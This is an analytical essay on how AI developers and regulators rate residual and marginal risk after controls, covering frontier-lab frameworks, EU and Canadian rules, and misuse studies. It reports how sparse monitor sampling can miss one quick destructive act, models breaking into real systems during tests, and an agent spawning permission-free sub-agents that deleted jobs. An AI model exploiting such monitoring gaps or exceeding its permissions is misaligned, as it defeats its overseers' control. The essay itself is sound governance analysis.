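This improves on a single score because a reader of the full report can see in the table which control is supposed to stop which harm, and where a control is missing. OpenAI also has to revisit the report when it changes a product so much that the report no longer applies, for example by letting customers retrain the model. A finding about residual risk therefore applies only to a particular release under particular conditions.

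However, the framework gives no numbers for the efficacy thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems fair. For example, OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate on cyber jailbreak tests, but the framework contains no figure to compare it with. OpenAI has the flexibility to set a suitable threshold for each launch, but it could also set one that the model already meets.

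The report also covers only "known" paths to harm. A control may work perfectly on every path in the table and have no effect on one that nobody has thought of.

### Matching a capability level with a control level

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a way to set those missing thresholds in advance. The developer first states a risk tolerance, the amount of risk it won't exceed, preferably as a probability and a severity per year. It then pairs a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign of danger such as a score on a hacking benchmark, with a key control indicator, which is a measurable sign that the controls are working, such as the number of jailbroken conversations per month.

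The pair works as an "if-then" rule. In their fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must reach security level 3, a standard for protecting model weights. This is supposed to keep the chance of $500m in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't reach the required control level, it must pause development.

Once the developer has fixed any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and control), the third follows. In the worked example above, the model adds $8m a year in losses without controls. If the developer tolerates at most $1m, its controls must block the model's help in at least 87.5% of attempts. The controls in the example block 90%, which is enough. If the next model raises attackers' success rate to 7% instead of 5%, it would add $16m without controls, and the developer would need to block at least 93.75%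 of attempts. Controls that still block 90% would leave $1.6m of added loss, which is more than the developer tolerates.

Campos and colleagues note that developers have few mitigations for the most serious risks, so in practice the controls are often fixed and developers can change only the capability. If blocking stays at 90% and the tolerance is $1m, the developer in the example can accept a model that would add at most $10m without controls. That limit corresponds to a success rate of 5.5%, so a capability threshold may already include an assumption about how good the controls will be.

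They would rather have regulators than companies set the tolerance. US aviation rules, for example, allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They found no AI developer that had set an explicit tolerance of this kind, so outsiders have to infer one from the controls each company chooses.

Campos and colleagues concede that the link between the indicators and the harm remains hard to quantify. For instance, security level 3 in their example makes the model harder to steal but does not stop a paying customer with a good jailbreak. They recommend separate indicators for controls on use, and a developer would need both kinds of indicator before claiming that the yearly risk is below 1%.

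They also recommend that each risk register entry list the inherent and residual risk levels of the developer's riskiest model alongside the control indicators.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Other industries present this reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers first try to eliminate each hazard. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity and document the residual risk. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

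Feakins and colleagues apply these steps to a model that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The developer can't eliminate the hazard because the knowledge comes from training data too large to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, then adds further training because the refusals are imperfect. The feedback training may also make the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The risk owner has to accept this risk too, so residual risk includes harm that the controls cause.

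UK safety regulation uses the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The risk owner can stop adding controls when the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In the worked example, the controls leave $0.8m of added loss. If another control would halve that for $50,000 a year, the developer should add it, but it could reasonably decline one that costs $40m. A fixed tolerance of $1m would have let it skip both, because the loss is already below that limit. ALARP is therefore stricter than a fixed tolerance about cheap controls, although it doesn't by itself guarantee that the remaining risk is small.

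Feakins and colleagues also think ALARP helps when a model has a tiny chance of causing human extinction, where the severity would appear to be infinite. That isn't obvious, because if the harm is infinite, no cost of preventing it is disproportionate. The risk owner could never stop adding controls, so someone still has to decide how small a probability is acceptable.

Their main complaint about AI safety cases is that most of the proposals they surveyed justify a release after the developer has already built the model. Aircraft engineers can point to design decisions made throughout development as well as to test flights without a crash. An AI developer that starts its safety case just before release has mostly test results to offer, and it can no longer change the training data cheaply.

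### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic assesses residual risk across its whole operation in "Risk Report: August 2026", which covers February to July. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three threat models from the report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm, and its misalignment rating takes the company's monitoring and security into account.

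Anthropic's earlier reports show how the argument works. In February, Anthropic first made claims about the model itself, including that it had limited ability to reason in ways people couldn't read. It then described its monitoring and security, and only then gave an overall assessment. The April update on Mythos Preview had the same parts and also covered specific pathways to harm. Monitoring matters because the claims about the model could be wrong, in which case a misaligned model would still have to act without anyone noticing in time.

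The rating therefore depends on how much activity the monitors cover. Anthropic checks samples of its internal traffic after the fact, at rates listed in the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. One monitor covers all extended-reasoning outputs from common agent software. Another checks 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. The second monitor eventually checks about half of the text from agent software. A filtering system passes about 50 cases a week to researchers.

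At a 0.2% sampling rate, a harmful action that takes a single request has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. If the sampling is random, the chance that at least one request is sampled rises to about 18% for an action that takes 100 requests and about 86% for one that takes 1,000. Sampling at this rate can work against a long campaign, but it offers almost no protection against one quick, destructive act. The monitor also has to recognise the problem in the requests it samples.

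Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". In a later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after those incidents. According to the commentary, the incidents happened in the traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%.

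The incidents came from tests without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in three cases, a misconfigured outside test environment let Claude models reach the internet, where they broke into real systems. In another case, the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets.

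These tests bear on residual risk even though customers use models with safeguards on, because Anthropic's report also covers internal and test use. If a company regularly runs its models without safeguards, the harm from those periods is part of the residual risk, and a rating that covers only normal operation would leave it out.

### Acceptable risk in EU law

The EU AI Act considers risk before controls at one stage and after controls at another. It classifies a system as "high-risk" mainly by its intended use. Software that ranks job applicants generally counts as high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and adding controls doesn't remove the software from that category. The provider then has to manage the risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, can be "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't give a number for "acceptable".

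This order avoids the circularity problem because controls can make a system acceptable but can't remove the obligation to have them. However, the category is a rough guide to danger, since a carefully built recruitment tool and a carelessly built one are both "high-risk".

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers of those with the most advanced capabilities. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example of the kind of policy the Code asks for, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Its imaginary developer defines risk tiers by capability, including at least one that its models haven't reached. The developer lists the mitigations each tier needs, checks how well they work, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty.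 It goes ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it adds mitigations and assesses the risk again.

METR's example tier for cyberattacks starts when a model succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must be able to stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before release, it also needs identity checks for the advanced abilities, monitoring for misuse, and refusals and filters. The tier resembles the paired indicators but has a weaker link to harm. METR warns that the listed mitigations may not be enough for their tier, so a developer that only implements them hasn't shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

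In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how its practices fit the EU Code and a Californian law. It includes a step called "systemic risk acceptance determination" and a risk tier for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier, so a company's documents can differ on what counts as a risk to accept.

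### What two imperfect controls let through

Developers usually rely on several controls, and estimates of residual risk often depend on how those controls combine. Suppose a model's refusals miss 10% of harmful requests and a separate classifier also misses 10%. If the misses are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of harmful requests get past both controls.

But the misses may have a common cause. A request in an unusual language, for example, could fool both controls. Suppose that a fifth of each control's misses have such a shared cause. Out of 1,000 harmful requests:

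- Each control misses 100.
- Both controls miss the same 20 because of the shared cause.
- Each control misses another 80 for its own reasons, and about 6 of these overlap by chance (8% of 8% of 1,000).

Together the controls let through about 26 requests, or 2.6%, instead of 10. Reliability engineers call this kind of calculation a beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures that the controls share.

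The error can change a rating. Suppose a model would add $80m a year in losses without controls, and the cut-off between "low" and "medium" is still $1m. If 1% of the harm gets through the controls, the added loss is $0.8m and the rating is "low", but if 2.6% gets through, the added loss is $2.1m and the rating rises to "medium".

Adding a third control of the same kind hardly helps. If it also misses 10% and has the same weakness, about 2.05% of requests still get through, compared with 0.1% if the three controls failed independently. A control that fails for different reasons, such as an identity check that doesn't depend on the wording of a request, would help more. The true figure may also be worse than 2.6%, because attackers don't choose requests at random and can use the shared weakness every time once they discover it.

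Two of Anthropic's controls, blocking and human review, failed together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers against biological weapons didn't run on traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access. According to the security commentary, the setting that switched off the classifiers also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged, so those conversations never reached human review.

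### Canada's 80% rule

Canada's federal government lowers a software system's impact score when enough controls are in place. Departments fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use software to make or support administrative decisions. Their answers produce a raw impact score and a mitigation score. The government deducts 15% from the raw score only if the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum. The resulting score determines the impact level, with Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that.

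| Raw score | Mitigation score | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 79% | 52% | III |
| 52% | 80% | 44.2% | II |
| 52% | 100% | 44.2% | II |
| 70% | 100% | 59.5% | III |

The system with a raw score of 52% drops a level when its mitigation score rises from 79% to 80%, so a department just short of 80% has a strong incentive to find one more question it can answer favourably. Going from 80% to 100% makes no further difference. The system with a raw score of 70% stays at the same level however much its department improves mitigation.

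At Level III, a person must make the final decision, but at Level II the software can decide without direct human involvement. If a department's other mitigations lower its level from III to II, it can therefore remove the human decision-maker, who is also a control. This is a government example of the circularity problem, and it arises because the final level alone determines which controls the department needs.

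The rule does have advantages. Departments get no credit for a few token measures, and the 15% limit means that even a perfect mitigation score can't turn a very high-impact system into a low-impact one. A sliding deduction, with 15% for a perfect score and proportionally less below it, would remove the jump at 80%. But it would keep the sharp boundary between the levels and make it easier to cross, since the system with a raw score of 52% would then reach Level II with a mitigation score of only about 26%.

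### Controls that exist only on paper

A Canadian department earns its mitigation points by describing what it does. This practice is open to the main objection to residual ratings, which is that developers have a reason to claim more controls than they have when counting a control lowers the rating. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", a term Feakins and colleagues use for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Campos and colleagues warn that without regular independent checks, risk management can become "purely performative".

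A rating of the remaining risk can be wrong without anyone being dishonest. For eleven months, Anthropic had working classifiers but didn't run them on part of its traffic. Any rating that assumed the classifiers covered those users was wrong at the time, although Anthropic later reviewed the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

The security commentary describes another case at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use wasn't covered by logging or automated monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

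Leaving controls out of the rating would avoid the objection, but would also ignore the controls that work. A better response is to have outsiders check the claims. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a procedure for external review of its risk reports. METR, which had seen some unpublished material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for that risk. Reviewers need access to unpublished material because companies have good reasons to keep some weaknesses secret. The public version of the August report lists ten controls that protect the model's weights, but Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

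Assessors can also credit a control only for the part of the system where it runs. Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests in tests but covers only 80% of the traffic. If harmful requests are spread evenly, it blocks 76% of them. For the model that would add $8m a year in losses, the remaining loss is $1.9m, or "medium". The test result alone would suggest $0.4m, or "low". If attackers find the uncovered traffic, they can cause the full $8m loss.

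## Weighing benefits, and counting only the harm a model adds

In the worked example, criminals would cause $12m of losses a year even without the AI model. The model adds $8m a year without controls, or $0.8m with them, and a regulator who banned it would prevent only that added loss. On the third view, a rating should measure this added harm and weigh it against the benefits the model adds.

### Why compare?

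An assessor who counts harm that would happen anyway will give a high rating to almost anything a criminal might use, including search engines and chemistry textbooks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from biosecurity. Open language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but people can also find that information on the internet. Researchers who look only at a model's answers may conclude that the model is dangerous, even though a comparison with web search might show that it adds almost nothing.

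Leaving out benefits causes a different mistake. Suppose two models each add $5m a year to losses from break-ins, but defenders use the first to prevent $40m of other losses a year and the second to prevent only $1m. A register that rates only harm gives both models the same level, even though withholding the first would leave companies $35m a year worse off and withholding the second would leave them $4m better off. Restricting a model also harms the companies that would have used it to find a flaw in time, although nobody can identify them.

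This argument is strong when someone must choose between releasing a model and restricting it, because only the differences between those options matter to the choice. It is also hard to apply, because the assessor needs evidence about what would happen without the model.

### Six steps for finding the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues set out a method for open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security and tried it on automated flaw-finding:

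1. **Identify the threat.** The assessor names the misuse, the people who would do it and their resources. Here, they range from lone hackers to groups that work for states.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their defences so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
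4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated flaw-finding with open models.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzer, and Google used them to explain what malware does.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

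They concluded that open models added little risk in this area at the time. That conclusion predates the AI-assisted attack on a web administration tool and Forescout's 2026 tests. These cases don't show how much of the harm comes from open weights in particular, but they mean an assessor would have to redo the fourth and sixth steps before using the 2024 result.

Their other example, fake sexual images of people made without their consent, came out differently. People had long made such images, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. Open image models still added considerable risk, because users could retrain them to depict a specific person, and people with no expertise could then run the result on a phone. A new tool can therefore add considerable risk even when the existing problem is already large.

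The third step includes society's controls in the rating. If an email filter catches most phishing messages regardless of who wrote them, a model that writes better ones may add less harm than one would expect from its test scores. The method doesn't specify whether to count the developer's own controls. Assessors have to decide this for closed models, but it matters little for models with open weights, because users can remove those controls.

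### What earlier misuse studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse. They judged whether each study covered each step fully, partly or not at all.

| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | Full | Part | None | None | Part | None |
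| Malware | Part | None | Part | None | Part | None |
| Disinformation | Full | Part | None | None | Part | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | None | Part | None | None | None |
| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Part | Part | Part | Part | Full |
| Sexual images without consent | Full | Part | None | Part | Part | None |
| Child sexual abuse images | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Six of the seven studies clearly identified a threat, but only one gave full evidence that open models had added to that threat. In that study, on child sexual abuse images, Thiel and colleagues first found that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They then traced most of the computer-generated images to one family of open models and explained why a surge in such images would be hard to control with existing laws and platform moderation.

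The disinformation study presented evidence that language models made propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the propagandist's other costs. A propagandist also has to run accounts, avoid moderation and find an audience, and Kapoor and colleagues think those costs probably outweigh the cost of writing. If writing is 10% of the budget, a model that writes for free saves the propagandist only 10%.

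Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger. They found that the research couldn't establish the marginal risk, not that the risk is low. Several of the authors worked for organisations that release or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, so they had some stake in a demanding standard of proof for harm. But the paper gives reasons for every score, so readers can dispute each one. Its method doesn't settle who has to supply the missing evidence. When the potential harm is extreme and the release can't be reversed, it seems reasonable to expect more of that evidence from the developer.

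### What the US government compared

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reviewed open models for the president in July 2024. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk or benefit counts as "marginal" only if it meets three conditions:

- It differs in size between models with open weights and models with closed weights.
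- It is greater than the risk or benefit from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the official dual-use definition.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those that developers have already released.

The last condition follows from the decision NTIA had to inform. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a restriction works best on models that developers haven't released yet. The conditions also apply to benefits, so an advocate of open weights can't count a benefit that a closed model provides equally well.

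These conditions suit a question about open weights, but they would work poorly for rating AI risk in general. If open and closed models both doubled the number of successful break-ins, the first condition would exclude the entire increase. A register that copied NTIA's result without its conditions would then show no added risk from AI, even though break-ins had doubled because of it.

NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks. It also recognised that evidence for holding back a model may arrive only after the model's release, because most research covers models that are already public. NTIA's partial answer is to watch the leading closed models, since open models are likely to match them within months or years.

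NIST's draft guideline on misuse also covers only marginal risk, but its comparison is broader. It advises developers to consider attackers' existing tools, numbers and motivation, along with barriers such as limited access to physical materials and how well society could defend itself. Developers should update the estimate when any of these factors change, so the rating of an unchanged model can rise or fall.

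NIST considers benefits separately from the risk estimate. Higher expected benefits can change how much risk an organisation will tolerate, but they don't change the estimate itself, so the harm stays visible. The weakness is that the developer sets its own tolerance and also earns the revenue, which gives it a reason to overstate the benefits.

### The same help for different attackers

The risk a model adds depends on what an attacker already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introductory article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an attacker's money, expertise, equipment and access as a ladder, and AI can supply some of the missing rungs. The ladder leads to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A high gate means the harm is difficult to cause, regardless of how severe it would be.

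A model can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply centrifuges. A novice who gets the explanation is still far from having a weapon, while a state with a civilian nuclear industry might save years of work. CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model.

The ladder also shows why added risk can appear suddenly. Suppose an attacker lacks four things, and each of four successive models supplies one. The first three models don't lead to any attacks, so an assessor who measures only completed harm finds no added risk from them. The fourth makes the attack possible, so it seems responsible for all the risk. Measuring progress through the steps, as well as final success, would reveal the earlier models' contributions.

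CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. These protocols were only text. In other research, experts used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the nearly 300 they tested were viable. The experts had specially trained models, DNA synthesis and a laboratory, so their success is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

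### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether help of this kind carries over to physical work. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to language models and the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

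The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three formed the core series: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Staff gave participants goals and an inventory but no protocols. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the language-model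 group than in the internet group.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore most probable, but the data are also compatible with a lower chance of success, no benefit, or more than a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main analysis they had registered in advance.

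The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the core sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. The trial therefore does not show that AI gives novices no help.

Still, it is good evidence against treating benchmark scores as a measure of added risk. The models did well on biology tests, yet they often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at cell culture. Some of this may reflect how people used the models, since 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for analysis.

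The result applies to novices with mid-2025 models and four hours of training in using them. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people may get better at using them. Hong and colleagues also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. They warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. To turn 1.4 into a risk level, an assessor would still need to know how many people would try, how many could obtain the materials, and what would happen if they succeeded.

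The internet group had no AI, while the other group could use models from three companies. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of access to these models, and it can't show how much any one company's models added beyond the other two's. The figures also measure a benefit, since a student who learns cell culture faster has gained a useful skill.

### Three ways to rate benefits

The simplest way to account for benefits is to give them their own column or section. NTIA does this, setting out risks and benefits side by side for public safety, geopolitics, society, and competition and research. Readers can see what they would give up by restricting open weights, such as cyber defence tools that small organisations can adapt. But they must still decide how much risk the benefits justify. The account of benefits may also be little more than a list. Kapoor and colleagues say the economic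 benefits of open models are largely undocumented, and that their own method has no way to weigh benefits against risks.

A net score does make that trade, by expressing both sides in the same unit, usually money, and subtracting expected harm from expected benefit. This works reasonably well when the same people gain and lose. If the unprotected model adds $8m a year to companies' losses from break-ins, but the same companies use it to prevent $5m a year in losses from other break-ins, a net cost of $3m a year is a fair summary.

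Assessors can also ask whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. CSIS includes this among the things an evaluation should measure. It notes, for example, that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Kapoor and colleagues write that in software security an attacker needs only one good flaw, but defenders have better access to their own systems.

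A comparison of offence and defence covers only benefits that reduce the same harm. For a biology model, faster vaccine research counts as a defensive benefit, but better crop yields don't, however valuable they are. The comparison also depends on timing. If attackers can exploit a flaw within four days and a hospital takes a month to install the patch, the attackers have the advantage even when both sides have equally good tools.

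### What a net score hides

Netting benefits against harms is least reliable when the benefits are frequent and modest and the harm is rare and extreme. In an invented example, 10 million people each gain $20 a year from a model, for a total of $200m, but the model also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $100bn. The expected harm is $100m a year, so the net benefit is $100m a year.

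If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 200, the expected harm is $500m and the net score becomes a loss of $300m. It is hard to tell these cases apart from experience, because the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 99% in the first and 95% in the second. The $200m of benefits arrives every year, and economists can measure it. A net score therefore combines a well-measured benefit with what may be a guess about harm, and whether the result is a gain or a loss depends on that guess.

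The score also doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. The 10 million users gain $20 each, but the people harmed in the disaster may never have used the model. A positive net score means that the users gain enough in total to compensate the victims in theory, but those who died can't be compensated and the survivors may not be.

Very different capabilities can also get the same net score. A capability that brings $1m of benefits and $1m of harm nets to zero, as does one that brings $1bn of each. The first hardly needs attention, but better controls on the second could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An assessor who publishes a net score should also publish the benefit and harm figures, with the range of uncertainty for each and the people they affect.

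### Vetted access to cyber capabilities

The balance between benefit and harm also depends on who gets the model, which matters for restricted releases like those of Mythos and Astra. NIST's list of possible mitigations includes limiting high-risk capabilities to users who are less likely to misuse them and to settings that are easier to monitor.

Developers vet users partly because they can't always judge a request by its content, and knowing who sent it can help. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, a request to find flaws in some code may be legitimate, and a defender and an attacker may word it identically.

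Suppose 1,000 people want a flaw-finding model. Of these, 990 are defenders who would each prevent $10,000 of losses a year, and ten are attackers who would each cause $2m of losses. Vetting admits 60% of the defenders but only one attacker.

| Access | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $9.9m | $20m | -$10.1m |
| Vetted users | $5.94m | $2m | +$3.94m |

The capability is the same in both rows, but its net effect changes from a loss to a gain. Any single balance that a register assigns to "finding flaws in software" depends on who is assumed to be using the capability, so the register should list those users.

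In this example, vetting loses the $3.96m of benefits that the 396 rejected defenders would have produced. Small organisations and independent researchers may find it hardest to prove who they are, even though they may have the fewest other defences. NTIA also sees value in giving legitimate users the same offensive tools as attackers, because security teams test their systems by imitating real attacks.

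The baseline also affects how much vetting matters. If an equally capable model is freely available, rejected attackers can use it instead, and so can many rejected defenders, so vetting does little to prevent harm or limit defensive work. Vetting is useful mostly before such a model appears, when defenders can find and patch flaws with a tool that most attackers don't yet have. An assessor should therefore rate vetted access for a stated period and revisit the rating when a similar open model appears.

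### When the baseline rises

The main objection to counting only added harm is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose twelve companies release models one after another, and each model adds $0.9m a year to losses from break-ins. Under the earlier cut-offs, where "low" means less than $1m and "high" means more than $10m, each release goes into the register as "low", even though together they add $10.8m a year, which is "high".

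Even if two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and attackers need only one, each company can truthfully claim that the harm would have happened without its model. The added harm is zero for each company separately and $8m for the two together.

The baseline should match the decision that the rating is meant to inform. The comparative view gives the correct figure for the twelfth company's decision, because that company would prevent only $0.9m of harm by holding back its model. But a regulator writes rules for all twelve companies. It is choosing between all twelve releases and none, so the correct figure for its decision is $10.8m. A company that plans several releases of its own should likewise add up the harm from all of them.

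NTIA anticipated part of this objection, warning that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. But its third condition raises the baseline with every open release, so anyone who applies it repeatedly needs a separate record of the total. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology avoids this problem. Against a fixed baseline, the second company in the example would already be "medium" and the twelfth would be "high".

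However, OpenAI lets its response to a rating depend on its rivals. Under a clause in the 2025 framework, it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that critics singled out this clause. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, and OpenAI then sets three conditions:

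- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably compared with the rival's.

The first condition is useful because it gives outsiders a chance to object. The second is weaker than it looks, because it is easiest to meet in the situation the clause covers. Suppose a rival releases a model that has no safeguards and adds $8m a year in losses. Attackers can get the help they want from that model, so OpenAI could relax the safeguards on an equally capable model without changing total losses much. OpenAI could meet the condition again the next time a rival released such a model.

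The third condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum. If a rival blocks 50% of harmful requests, OpenAI could satisfy the condition by blocking 60%. If the next rival blocks only 30%, 40% would be enough.

A baseline can also fall if the rival later adds safeguards or a court shuts its service down. Attackers would then turn to OpenAI's less protected model, and the harm it adds would rise even though OpenAI hadn't released anything new. None of the three conditions requires OpenAI to restore its original safeguards when this happens. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It has since announced a rewrite, which could fix both gaps by setting a minimum level of protection that no rival's release can lower and by requiring a new assessment whenever the rival's model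 changes or disappears.

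## Why controls go missing from ratings

Each of the three views allows for controls, but in several published registers controls have little or no effect on the rating, and readers can easily miss this. Research has a similar gap, as only one of the seven misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed fully covered existing defences.

Leaving controls out of a rating is reasonable if the rating comes before the controls and the register records that it did. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a journal article, argues that developers should evaluate the most dangerous capabilities before deployment, so there is time to add safety measures. A rating made at that stage can't count measures nobody has chosen yet.

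A rating that leaves out controls misleads people who read it as the current level of danger. *Virologist Opinions*, an article on AI and dual-use research, warns that relying solely on the theoretical potential for misuse may lead to overestimates. Readers can tell whether a rating counts controls by checking whether any of its inputs would change if a control stopped working.

### Registers, column by column

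The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools rates specialised software, such as programs that design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. RAND Europe, a research institute, produced it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. The researchers collected 1,131 tools from the literature, experts and targeted searches, then narrowed these to 367 that might have frontier capabilities, and then to a final 57 (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*).

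RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* assessed each shortlisted tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the results into a composite score. It rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

Zakaria doesn't name safeguards among the inputs to the score, though the recommendations call for investment in technical safeguards and oversight. Restricting a tool to selected researchers does affect the score indirectly, because it makes the tool less available. But adding a filter that blocked the design of dangerous sequences wouldn't obviously change either availability or maturity.

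This omission probably makes little difference to most of the Red ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that 8 of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Users can often remove safeguards from open-source software, so those safeguards would deserve little credit. The review also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards. Developers' safeguards could therefore matter mainly for the other five Red tools, if those have any.

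The Index also leaves out society's controls, such as the screening of DNA orders. This matters less for its stated purpose of choosing tools for deeper assessment, because a control that reduced the risk from all 57 tools equally wouldn't change their order. The omission matters a lot for estimating how likely a Red tool is to contribute to an outbreak, and the name "Risk Index" encourages that use.

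The table of capabilities in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) includes controls. Its row for data analysis lists faster discovery, exposure of private data and data governance, which read as a benefit, a risk and a control, followed by the tier "Low". But the paper assigns tiers according to how misuse-relevant capability, accessibility and potential consequences interact. Data governance isn't part of that rule, so the tier would presumably still be "Low" without it.

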